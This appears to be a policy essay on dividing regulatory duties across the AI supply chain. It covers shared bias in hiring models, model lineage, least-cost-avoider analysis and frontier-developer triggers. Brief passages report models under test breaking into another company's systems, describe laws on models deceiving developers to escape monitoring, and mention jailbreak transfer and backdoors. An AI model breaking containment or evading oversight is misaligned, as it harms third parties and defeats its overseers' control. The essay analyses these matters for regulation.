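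*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of language models on multiple-choice questions. On one set of 12,032 questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% expected from random guessing. On another set, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often in these cases, but accurate models also tended to share errors when they had neither in common. Some shared errors may arise because a wrong answer is tempting, so buying from a different company may not prevent them.

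Kim and colleagues then had 20 language models score real résumés, and they simulated employers who each interviewed the top-scoring quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently at random, only 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. When 20 employers used a variety of models, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants may have been poor candidates. When employers could keep making offers until they had filled their vacancies, monoculture benefited the applicants who were hired, because they received more offers and so ended up at employers they liked better.

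A newer study, *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), tested open-weight models released by ten companies in 2025 or later. Each model chose between two invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age. They called an applicant "systemically excluded" if at least nine of the ten models preferred the rival more than half the time. If each model had independently been equally likely to prefer either applicant, this would have happened about 1% of the time.

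The rate was 5.6% for "base" models, which had only learned to predict text, and 17.3% after the companies trained them further to follow instructions. Most of the increase came from models agreeing about qualifications, which employers would welcome. But the extra training also made eight of the ten models less favourable to older applicants. The models excluded 20.1% of applicants over 40, compared with 14.5% of those under 40. The test used short profiles and fairly small models, so the exact rates may not carry over to commercial hiring tools, but it is still good evidence that models from ten different companies can share a bias.

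Models can make correlated errors without sharing a fault. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. But if two careful forecasters independently give an event a 20% chance and it happens, both will be wrong by the same amount. A regulator should therefore compare the overlap between AI tools with the overlap between competent people doing the same job. For example, if several AI tools reject an applicant for lack of a licence, that is no sign of a fault if many experienced recruiters would do the same.

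### Tracing a model's ancestors

Vendors often build on models that someone else has already modified, so finding a model they share can mean going back several generations. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced these generations among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using publishers' labels of which models they had modified. One family began with a version of IBM's Granite language model and had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Only 18 of them came directly from IBM's model, and the other 128 were at least two steps away.

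Information about a model tends to be lost as developers build new models from it. Laufer and colleagues found that documentation gets shorter with each generation and that licences drift from restrictive to permissive, sometimes contrary to the original model's terms. Only 67% of the models they studied had a model card, the document that normally describes a model's uses and limits.

Many publishers do not name a parent model. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) audited 1.92 million Hugging Face models and found that 29.6% had a label naming the model they were based on and 7.1% had one naming their training data. A missing label does not prove a hidden parent, since someone may have trained the model from scratch. Many of these models also matter little, because only 7.7% had received even one "like" from a user. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) measures use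 better by counting downloads. Fine-tuned models account for 21% of downloads, models with further general training for 16%, and quantized models for 4%. Models modified at least twice account for 7%.

Ancestry matters for security as well as fairness. According to *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026), prompts designed to defeat a particular model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed on unrelated models. A prompt that defeats one open-weight model in Case B could therefore defeat many others. Some methods of finding a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker has planted in a model, also work less well without the parent model's parameters.

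One proposed remedy is an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and data that went into a product. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) warns that such lists will be of little use for audits until someone can recover the information missing from them. *modelDNA* (2026) presents a tool that can recover some of it by sampling a model's parameters, comparing them with those of known models and estimating the probability that one descends from another. The signs of ancestry often survive fine-tuning, merging and quantization. But the tool needs the parameters, so a regulator investigating a model that runs only on its developer's servers would need the developer's cooperation or a legal power to inspect it.

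A regulator could also look for models that give suspiciously similar answers. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two models were related. Such a match doesn't prove that the models share an origin, but it is a good reason to ask whether they do.

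### How financial regulators find shared suppliers

Financial regulators face a similar problem, because hundreds of banks may unknowingly depend on the same technology company. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for information technology services and make it available to their supervisors. For services that support critical functions, firms must also record the important subcontractors, so they have to look beyond their direct suppliers.

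Three EU authorities, responsible for banking, insurance and securities markets, combine the registers and decide which suppliers are critical. They consider how badly a large failure at a supplier would disrupt financial services, how important the firms that depend on the supplier are, and how far those firms rely on it for critical functions, directly or through subcontractors. They also consider how easily customers could switch to another supplier. The authorities can inspect a critical supplier, demand information from it and recommend changes. They can fine it for refusing to supply information or allow an inspection.

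The first list, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It came out on the day of the Cloudflare outage and did not include Cloudflare, OpenAI or Anthropic.

The UK Treasury can designate "critical third parties" based on how essential their services are and how many and what kinds of firms depend on them. The detailed rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the delay and urged the government to designate major AI and cloud providers.

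Much of this procedure would work for shared outages in AI. A regulator could ask the four hiring vendors which models, cloud companies and other essential services they use, combine the answers and find that nine employers depend on one model. The regulator would need only four reports, which could stay confidential. The main difficulty is deciding who has to file. Financial supervisors license banks and know where to find them, but an employer or a small software vendor normally needs no licence to use AI. Starting with vendors in a few areas such as hiring, credit and health care would be more realistic than asking every business for a register.

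The procedure is less useful for shared mistakes, because DORA is mainly about keeping services running and secure. A model can run without interruption and still reject the same good applicants everywhere it is used. A register of contracts could also miss an open-weight model that a vendor downloaded for free. An AI register would have to include the model's name and version, the models it is known to derive from, and the main changes the vendor made.

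Substitutability also means something different here. During an outage, a vendor needs another model that works, but to avoid a shared mistake, it needs one that makes different errors. The tests by Kim and Bone suggest that such a model may be hard to find. Switching also takes work, because the vendor would have to retest its product, which may depend on one model's quirks, as Hopkins and colleagues note.

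Existing AI law does not fill this gap. The EU AI Act has rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", but Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* that the Act more or less equates systemic risk with large-scale harm and overlooks how failures spread between connected systems. By that reasoning, a modest model used by most hiring vendors could deserve more attention than its abilities alone would suggest.

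### Moving duties upstream or adding a backup

Before giving a shared supplier the heaviest duties, the regulator needs to know whether the supplier could find or repair the fault more effectively than its customers. If the model in the four-vendor example consistently underrates older applicants, its developer can correct the model once. Otherwise, three vendors must each discover the problem and work around it. This is a good reason to require the developer to test for the bias, warn the vendors and offer a repair.

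The developer would first have to know that hiring vendors depend on its model. The regulator could notify the developer once it found the dependency in the registers, and the extra duties could begin on the date of that notice. Until then, the developer would not be responsible for a use it had no way of knowing about.

Duties should stay with vendors and employers for faults they cause. If one vendor fine-tuned the model on ten years of biased hiring decisions, testing the original model would not reveal the problem. If the employers all chose the same harsh cutoff, even a perfect model could produce the same unfair result at each of them.

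Backup duties are better suited to outages, and how strict they should be depends on what happens while the service is down. An employer can usually wait a day or have staff read job applications, so a written plan may be enough. A hospital that relies on AI to spot urgent scans might need a second system ready to take over. In that case the regulator should check that the backup doesn't share a cloud company, or a service such as Cloudflare, with the main system.

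A different kind of check protects against shared mistakes better than a second model does. If the nine employers each interviewed a random 5% of the applicants their tools rejected, someone rejected by all nine tools would have a 37% chance (1 − 0.95⁹) of at least one interview. The employers would have to conduct extra interviews, many with unsuitable people, so a regulator would want evidence of a serious shared fault before requiring this.

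Bone and colleagues recommend that central regulators run standardised audits to measure how far different firms' biases are correlated, because no single firm can see the pattern. In the example, the regulator could send the same 1,000 test applications to all four vendors and count how many good applicants every tool rejects. If each tool wrongly rejects 10% and their errors are independent, all four would wrongly reject an average of 0.1 of the 1,000 applicants. Ten or more such rejections would suggest a common cause, even if no vendor had disclosed which model it used. The regulator could then ask the vendors about their models and training data, and decide whether the developer, the vendors or the employers could correct the fault.

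## Comparing actors: who can prevent the harm, at what cost, and can be supervised

Several actors can often correct the same fault, so a regulator needs criteria for choosing between them. The main criteria are each actor's control over the cause, knowledge of the context, cost of prevention, resources and benefit from the activity. The number of firms to supervise and whether the law applies to them also matter.

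### What each criterion favours

*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) explains the Act's division of duties by four principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. The control principle favours holding responsible whoever designed or operated the part that failed, such as the developer if a model's built-in safeguards were weak, or the deployer if nobody checked the output. The paper notes that the Act relaxes some duties for developers of open-weight models because they cannot control what happens after release. This is a good reason not to make them monitor use, but it does not justify excusing them from testing, since they have full control until release.

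Firms close to where an AI system is used know more about the context, so they can foresee some harms better than the developer can. The developer of a language model can foresee that someone will try to write malware with it. But an employer is better placed to foresee discrimination in its own hiring, and a hospital to foresee that busy doctors will trust a diagnostic tool too much.

The developer usually has more resources, including the researchers and computing power to look for biases and security flaws. Brown warns that small companies selling AI services directly to customers may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. But some checks require local data that even a well-resourced developer lacks. Only a hospital can check a diagnostic tool against its own patients' records, and a developer could not do this for every customer.

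The benefit criterion resembles the "polluter pays" principle. In Teichmann's example, a bank that saves money by automating credit scoring should spend some of the savings on compliance. The criterion does little to help a regulator choose between actors, because almost every firm in the network profits from AI. It is a better argument against exempting any actor completely. Teichmann suggests that deployers with no duties might use AI recklessly on the grounds that the provider had certified it.

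A regulator with limited staff will prefer to supervise a group with few members. The European Commission and its AI Office enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models directly, while national authorities supervise other AI systems. Teichmann attributes this arrangement partly to the small number of model providers. The EU also wanted to avoid repeating its experience with data protection law, where Ireland's regulator effectively determined how quickly the law was enforced across Europe.

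The law can reach an actor only if an agency or court can identify it and compel it to obey. Depending on the case, this can be a reason to place obligations on the developer or on those who use its model. A foreign hacker is beyond the reach of most regulators, but the company that trained the hacker's model may not be. In hiring, the employer is usually within the country, while the developer may be abroad.

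| Criterion | Case A: unfair hiring tool | Case B: model that helps attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the cause | Vendor for the scores, employer for the cutoff | Attacker for the attack, developer for the model's skills |
| Knowledge of the context | Employer | Attacker, and to some extent whoever can see the requests |
| Cost of prevention | Depends on the fault | Probably the developer, before release |
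| Resources | Developer, then vendor | Developer and compute provider |
| Benefit from the activity | Vendor and employer | Attacker and developer |
| Number of firms to supervise | Developer, then vendor | Chip maker, compute provider and developer |
| Reach of the law | Employer | Usually anyone but the attacker |

For unclear cases, Teichmann suggests asking who controls the relevant aspect of the model and can fix it. This works when one firm meets both conditions, but in Case A the employer controls the cutoff while the vendor is better equipped to test its effect.

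### Why upstream rules are blunt and downstream rules are hard to enforce

The further upstream a rule applies, the more uses it affects and the less the regulated firm knows about each of them. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of export controls on advanced chips, which restrict medical research and climate modelling as much as weapons development.

Developers face a milder form of the problem. Suppose a model receives 10,000 requests to find flaws in software, 9,990 from people securing their own systems and 10 from attackers. If the developer makes the model refuse all of them, it blocks 999 useful requests for every harmful one. That might still be worthwhile if a single attack could shut down a hospital, but not if the typical attack defaced a website. A firm that verified its customers' identities could serve the people securing their own systems and refuse the attackers, unless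 the attackers had convincing fake identity documents.

Downstream rules can be much more precise. In one of Curl and Rozenshtein's examples, a platform forbids customers from using its AI tools for political advertisements without restricting political speech more broadly. But the firms that must check what the customers are doing may have neither the staff nor a strong incentive to do it well.

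*The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* (Coleman, 2005) describes the same difficulty with careless driving, suggesting that a government might need a police officer at every intersection to fine every negligent driver. Most legal systems instead let injured people sue, which saves on policing but leaves most careless driving unpunished. Lawsuits work less well for hiring tools, since rejected applicants may not suspect anything is wrong.

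Curl and Rozenshtein propose three questions for judging whether a regulator can enforce a rule. Can anyone observe whether firms comply? Does an agency have the authority, expertise and budget to act? Are the consequences serious enough to deter violations? A regulator can easily observe whether a developer submitted a model for review before release, but would find it much harder to observe whether 10,000 employers read the scores with care.

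Moving a duty upstream therefore makes it easier to enforce but also affects more harmless uses. A regulator can reduce this effect by choosing an upstream duty that leaves harmless uses alone. For example, a requirement to test a model and report the results restricts harmless uses much less than a limit on who may buy chips.

### The least-cost avoider

A regulator can weigh many of these considerations together by estimating what each possible rule would cost. Pardolesi and Tassone (2008), in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, trace this approach in tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, to a 1947 ruling by the American judge Learned Hand. Under Hand's formula, a person who fails to take a precaution is negligent if B < PL, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it and L is the resulting loss. For example, a firm should take a precaution that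 costs less than $10,000 if it would prevent a 1% chance of a $1 million loss.

Hand's formula tests one party's behaviour but does not determine which of several parties should act. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi took up that question in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), arguing that the law should place the costs of accidents on the "cheapest cost avoider", the actor that can prevent a harm most cheaply. Lawyers now often call this actor the least-cost avoider. Calabresi's aim was to minimise the total cost of accidents and of preventing them, while also counting the cost of spreading losses and of running the legal system.

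Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed a more practical version in 1972, in which a court would ask which party was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. The ability to act is essential, because making a hospital pay for a diagnostic tool's mistakes will prevent few of them if the hospital can neither repair the tool nor do without it.

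Calabresi wrote mainly about who should pay after an accident. A firm that expects to pay can decide for itself which precautions are worthwhile. A regulator that imposes a testing duty makes that decision for the firm, so it needs a better estimate of what the test costs and how much harm it prevents.

### One developer and 200 deployers

Suppose one developer supplies an AI system to 200 deployers, and without any new duty the system is expected to cause $10 million of harm a year. The developer can halve the harm by spending $2 million. If each deployer spends $20,000 on its own checks, or $4 million in total, the checks remove 60% of whatever harm remains. The best rule minimizes the total cost of precautions and remaining harm.

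With no duty, the total cost of precautions and harm is $10 million. A duty on the developer alone reduces it to $7 million, with $2 million spent on the precaution and $5 million of harm remaining. A duty on the deployers alone reduces it to $8 million, with $4 million spent on precautions and $4 million of harm remaining. If both have duties, they spend $6 million and $2 million of harm remains, so the total is also $8 million. The developer should therefore carry the duty alone, because once it has acted, the deployers would spend $4 million to prevent another $3 million of harm.

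The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Who has the duty | Cost of precautions | Total in the original example | Total if the developer prevents only 10% | Total if the initial harm is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Developer | 2 | 7 | 11 | 17 |
| Deployers | 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Both | 6 | 8 | 9.6 | 12 |

In Case A, the developer of the general-purpose model might prevent only 10% of the harm, because so much of it depends on the vendor's training data and the employers' cutoffs. A duty on that developer would then be worse than no duty, since the developer would spend $2 million to prevent $1 million of harm, and the deployers should act instead.

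But someone has to check that the deployers comply. If an inspection costs $10,000 per firm, inspecting all 200 adds $2 million and raises the deployers' total from $8 million to $10 million, at which point the duty has no net benefit. Inspecting the developer would cost only $10,000, but it would do little good if the developer's precaution barely works.

Inspecting a sample is cheaper. If the regulator visited one deployer in five each year and all 200 still complied, the total cost would be $8.4 million. A deployer that skips the checks saves $20,000, so with a one-in-five chance of an inspection, the fine would have to exceed $100,000 to make cheating unprofitable. With a one-in-100 chance, it would have to exceed $2 million, more than many small firms could pay. Curl and Rozenshtein also report that the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity. Rare inspections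 with very large fines are therefore a doubtful way to save money.

When the initial harm is $30 million and the developer can again halve it, both it and the deployers should have duties. After the developer has acted, the deployers can spend $4 million to prevent another $9 million of harm. The total cost, including the remaining harm, is then $12 million, or $14 million if the regulator inspects every deployer, compared with $17 million if only the developer has a duty. With these precautions, adding the deployers' duty is worthwhile once the initial harm exceeds about $13.3 million, or $20 million if the regulator inspects them all.

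The result also depends on which costs are counted. Suppose the developer's precaution makes the system refuse some harmless requests, and customers lose $1.5 million worth of useful work. Counting that loss raises the developer's total in the original example from $7 million to $8.5 million, and the deployers become the better choice if inspections are cheap. Firms may also respond to a rule by changing their prices, products or suppliers, which would change these totals.

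### When nobody knows who the cheapest avoider is

Regulators rarely have such figures. Curl and Rozenshtein imagine an AI system that gives a user plausible but false medical advice. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the firm offering the service could have added a warning, the platform that spread the advice could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. Reasonable people will disagree about which of these measures would have been cheapest or most effective.

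Developers and the firms that build applications are probably best placed to prevent unpredictable failures, such as invented facts. For deliberate misuse, the principle may favour holding the user responsible. That is sensible for a fraudster the police can find, but it offers little protection in Case B if the attacker is anonymous or works for a foreign government.

Sometimes a rough estimate is enough. In the original example, the developer's duty is better than the deployers' if its precaution prevents more than 40% of the harm, so the regulator only needs good evidence of which side of 40% the figure is on. If 10% and 50% seem equally likely, the developer's expected total is $9 million, compared with $8 million for the deployers. Full inspections raise the deployers' total to $10 million, which makes the developer the better choice despite the uncertainty. The regulator should be careful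 about where its estimates come from, since a developer has reason to overstate the cost of a duty it hopes to avoid.

Medicine is a harder case. Price and Cohen (2023), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, emphasise that the same AI system can perform very differently from place to place. They say, in a passage that Curl and Rozenshtein quote, that neither the developer nor the hospital is quite in a position to be the cheapest avoider. The developer can change the system, but the hospital is better placed to measure how it performs on local patients.

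Price and Cohen would make hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries on their premises, if the hospitals can obtain the information they need to adapt and monitor the AI. A developer that keeps this information secret would take on the liability instead. This is a clever solution because the developer's secrecy may be the reason the hospital's precautions are expensive. In the 200-deployer example, if missing documentation raised the cost of each deployer's checks from $20,000 to $60,000, the deployers' total costs would rise from $8 million to $16 million. The rule would be harder to apply where the developer never collected the information.

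*Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (Logue, 2026) argues that manufacturers and deployers should pay for physical injuries, including those from medical AI, even if they were not at fault. Its reason is that they can prevent the injuries at the lowest cost of any party the law can deter. Patients are hard to deter because they misjudge risks and because their health insurers do not charge them more for using risky AI products. This is a persuasive case against leaving the cost with patients, but it does not settle how to divide the cost between the hospital and the developer, since Logue's "enterprise" includes both.

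If nobody can identify the cheapest avoider, *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) proposes placing the cost on whoever can most easily induce that party to act. In Case A this is probably the vendor, which has contracts with both the developer and the employers. It could pay the developer for a less biased model, or offer employers a discount for sharing their results. But a small vendor might have too little influence over a large developer for this to work.

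### When precautions depend on each other

The 200-deployer example assumes that each precaution helps on its own. The precautions partly substitute for each other, because the deployers' checks prevent $6 million of harm if the developer does nothing but only $3 million if the developer has already acted.

Precautions can also be complements, each more effective when the other is in place. Suppose that the developer's $2 million pays for documentation that is useless unless deployers act on it, and that the deployers' $4 million pays for checks that are useless without the documentation. Together they prevent 80% of the harm. A duty on the developer alone brings the total cost of precautions and remaining harm to $12 million, and a duty on the deployers alone brings it to $14 million, so a regulator who compared the actors one at a time would conclude that neither should have a duty. Duties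 on both bring the total to $8 million, which is $2 million less than doing nothing. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds this kind of dependence throughout the network and observes that reducing risk usually requires measures by several actors and timely access to one another's knowledge.

The threat of liability may fail to make anyone take a precaution, even when only one actor needs to take it. In *Least-Cost Avoidance*, Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007) study accidents that either of two parties could prevent, where neither knows the other's costs. Suppose that a developer and a vendor could each prevent a $10 million loss for about $6 million, and a court will make whichever had the lower cost pay for the loss. Each thinks it has a 50% chance of being that firm, so it expects to pay $5 million if neither acts. Neither will spend $6 million to avoid an expected payment of $5 million,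 even though society would gain about $4 million if one of them did.

Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa call this the "tragedy of common safety", because one party pays for the precaution while both escape the risk of liability. A fine for failing to take the precaution solves the problem, because the firm must pay it whether or not an accident happens. This supports giving a named actor a clear duty in advance. But their model assumes an ideal regulator and, as they acknowledge, leaves out the danger that companies will influence a real one.

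*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) raises a related problem with concentrating duties on one actor: if several parties could each reduce a harm, any party that has nothing to lose will spend too little on prevention. In its example, a human supervisor who approves an AI system's final step is exposed to liability, but the designer of the memory software that caused the error is not. The problem is most serious when the parties' precautions are complements, meaning that each works better when the others are also taken. Where the developer can prevent most of the harm alone at low cost, as in the original example, it is efficient for the deployers to take no precautions.

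### Who bears the harm that remains

The rule with the lowest total cost can still place that cost on the wrong people. In the original example, that rule leaves $5 million of harm, which job applicants or patients may have to bear. Giving both groups of firms a duty reduces the harm to $2 million but raises the total cost by $1 million, because the firms spend $4 million more. A legislator who considered a dollar of harm to those people worse than $1.33 of extra spending by firms would therefore choose both duties.

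Calabresi and Melamed also considered goals other than efficiency, namely how the law distributes wealth and "other justice reasons", although they admitted it was hard to say what these reasons were. Coleman thinks even this frames too much in terms of costs. People owe one another a duty of care, and in Coleman's view someone who breaches it and causes harm has wronged the victim and must put things right. The important question is then who wronged whom, which may have little to do with who could have prevented the harm most cheaply.

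Suppose an employer in Case A knowingly uses a tool that marks down applicants over 50. The vendor might be able to remove the bias for a few thousand dollars, far less than hundreds of employers would spend working around it. That is a strong reason to make the vendor test and repair the tool, but it does not excuse the employer, which chose to keep rejecting people because of their age. The law can require the vendor to prevent the discrimination and still let the applicants claim compensation from the employer.

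## Placing the heaviest duties on large model developers

In Case B the attacker may be anonymous or abroad, but the developer can check the model for dangerous skills before anyone else has it. The EU and several US states have therefore put their heaviest duties on the developers of the most capable models, often called frontier models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that the United States has five to ten such companies.

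A regulator can realistically supervise a small number of large developers. An agency with 120 inspectors could assign 20 to each of six developers. With 6,000 employers to supervise, each inspector would be responsible for 50. Large developers can also afford to comply. A $10 million safety team adds 1% to a $1 billion research budget, but it might cost more than a small software vendor earns in a year. A developer's fix to a model can also reach many products, though not the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

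In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) replies that frontier developers can't and shouldn't be expected to manage the risks alone, because the risks arise in every industry that applies AI. That is clearly right for Case A, where the employer chooses the cutoff. In Case B, it is a good reason for hospitals and power companies to strengthen their own defences, which would also protect them against models no regulator has tested. But a hospital can't examine a model it has never seen, so someone still has to test the model before release.

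### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were still being tested broke into Hugging Face's systems, an incident that a lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) calls shocking even by the standards of AI safety research. No vendor, employer or outside user had the models yet, so nobody further down the supply chain could have controlled them, and a law whose duties began at release would have applied too late.

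California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) partly covers this earlier period. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), large developers must publish a safety framework that addresses their internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around its developer's oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

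The duty to report incidents is narrower. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, and catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. If a model under test broke into another company's servers and caused $50 million of damage but no injuries, its developer would have to report this only if the model had also deceived it in that way.

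Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that under a 2026 federal draft, the Great American AI Act, an incident could be reportable without causing actual harm. A regulator would learn more under that definition, since near misses are probably far more common than billion-dollar disasters. It is less clear whether the EU AI Act covers unreleased models, because its duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market.

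### How a law can pick out these developers

A law needs a trigger, meaning a measurable condition that determines whom it covers. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a trigger set too broadly imposes unnecessary rules on fairly harmless models. SB 53 lists some useful tests for a trigger: a company should be able to tell before training whether the law will cover it, the check should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer.

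Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, does fairly well on these tests. For a standard language model, a common estimate is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in training. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the model's errors. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs about 1.02 × 10²⁶, just over California's line of 10²⁶.

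A fixed threshold for training compute covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. If a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $139 million. If the price then halved every two years, the same run would cost about $17 million six years later, and the law would cover much smaller firms.

A training compute threshold can also miss capable models. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that was better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models but almost certainly used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Models of this type perform better when they use more computing power on each answer, which a count of training operations leaves out. The count is also open to dispute. SB 53 includes fine-tuning and other later training by the developer, but it does not specify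 whether to include training runs that failed and had to restart, or the computing used to generate artificial training data.

Revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that exceed the compute threshold and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Legislators first set the figure at $100 million and raised it in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Revenue is easy to check in audited accounts, but a start-up with a dangerous model and billions from investors may have almost no revenue.

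A rule based on research and development spending would catch that start-up, because such spending measures how hard a company is trying to reach the frontier. It would miss a company that built a dangerous model cheaply. Outsiders would also find this spending harder to verify than revenue, because a company has to decide which staff, chips and experiments count as AI research.

Measured capability is closest to what legislators care about in Case B. A law could cover any model that completes a set of attacks in a sealed test network. But the developer would not know whether the law applied until it had trained the model, and a poor test might miss skills that attackers later brought out. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider it a more serious problem that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding them brought new legal duties.

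The number of users measures reach, which is useful for judging the risk of shared mistakes and outages, such as those of the hiring tools that nine employers depended on. It is a poor guide to Case B, because one malicious user may be enough to cause harm, and the OpenAI models in the July incident had no outside users at all. Nobody can reliably count the users of an open-weight model once it has been downloaded. The EU uses reach as one factor among several and presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

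Designation lets an authority name a developer or model after weighing several facts. The European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, test results and reach. A developer whose model is above that threshold can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. Designation can cover cases that fall outside a formula, but only if the authority acts. The UK Treasury, for example, was slow to designate the financial sector's critical suppliers.

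Four invented developers show how these triggers can disagree.

| Developer | Training operations | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Dangerous skills? | Over the EU compute line? | Over both California lines? | Over a $1 billion research line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab | 3 × 10²⁶ | $20 billion | $10 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up | 2 × 10²⁶ | $50 million | $1.5 billion | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
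| Small lab | 8 × 10²⁴ | $40 million | $80 million | Yes | No | No | No |
| Bank | 2 × 10²⁵ | $100 billion | $200 million | No | Yes | No | No |

The EU threshold covers the bank's harmless model but not the small lab's dangerous one. Under California's thresholds, the start-up has only the lighter duties that apply to every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A threshold based on capability would cover all three dangerous models, but only after someone had tested them.

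A law can reduce this problem by using different triggers for different duties. It could require every developer above a low compute or spending threshold to test its models, and make the heavier duties depend on the results. Developers above the threshold would gain nothing by refusing to test, though they might still test halfheartedly. SB 53 does something similar by requiring large developers to define their own capability thresholds and explain what they will do when a model reaches them.

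None of these duties apply to small labs. The California legislature acknowledged in the Act's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

Triggers also differ in how quickly they can be changed. The European Commission can amend the 10²⁵ threshold, subject to a veto by the European Parliament or the member states' governments. In California, an earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer. The final Act only requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the legislature must pass them. Leaving the decision to elected legislators makes it more accountable, but a yearly review followed by a new bill is slow when companies release new models every few months.

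### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use a company's characteristics as the main trigger for regulation. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. They expect such a trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the models do.

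Their stronger argument is that many dangers do not come from any single model. A spy might steal an algorithm that lets a hostile government build a powerful model, or an employee might sabotage the company's safety systems. A company could also have one model that is good at carrying out long tasks but lacks knowledge of biological weapons, and a weaker model that has this knowledge. Each might pass its own safety test, but the two could be dangerous together. A rule applied to one model at a time could miss all these cases.

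They compare AI companies with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. US law therefore regulates banks largely as companies and drugs one product at a time. The July incident fits the comparison because safety depended on how well OpenAI isolated its tests as well as on what the models could do.

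Regulating the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a "new" model. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software. If a law required a safety report for every new model, a small change might require a full report while a major change required none. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers could instead report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies they find, and disclose big decisions between reports.

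One objection is that a company could divide its research among subsidiaries to keep each one below the $1 billion threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply, convincingly, that courts and agencies already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that such a scheme would be obvious in an industry with so few frontier firms. SB 53 already guards against this by adding affiliates' revenue together.

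A harder objection is that the trigger would miss dangerous models from smaller companies. If models well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, rules for the biggest spenders would not be enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They maintain that frontier companies would still need special rules, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear there first. They also favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

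The $1 billion trigger may also need updating more often than its proponents hope. A company that spends $300 million a year on AI research and doubles its spending annually would pass $1 billion within two years, even if it remained far behind the leaders. The sample definition of the research covered also depends partly on whether the company aims to match typical human reasoning, which would be easy to dispute.

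A legislature can combine the two approaches. SB 53 identifies large developers by a model's training compute and the company's revenue, but many of its duties cover company-wide matters such as cybersecurity and internal governance. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such a mixture could be a sensible intermediate step. It gives a regulator most of the benefits of supervising the company, although the start-up in the table would still escape the heaviest duties.

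### What the EU and three US states require

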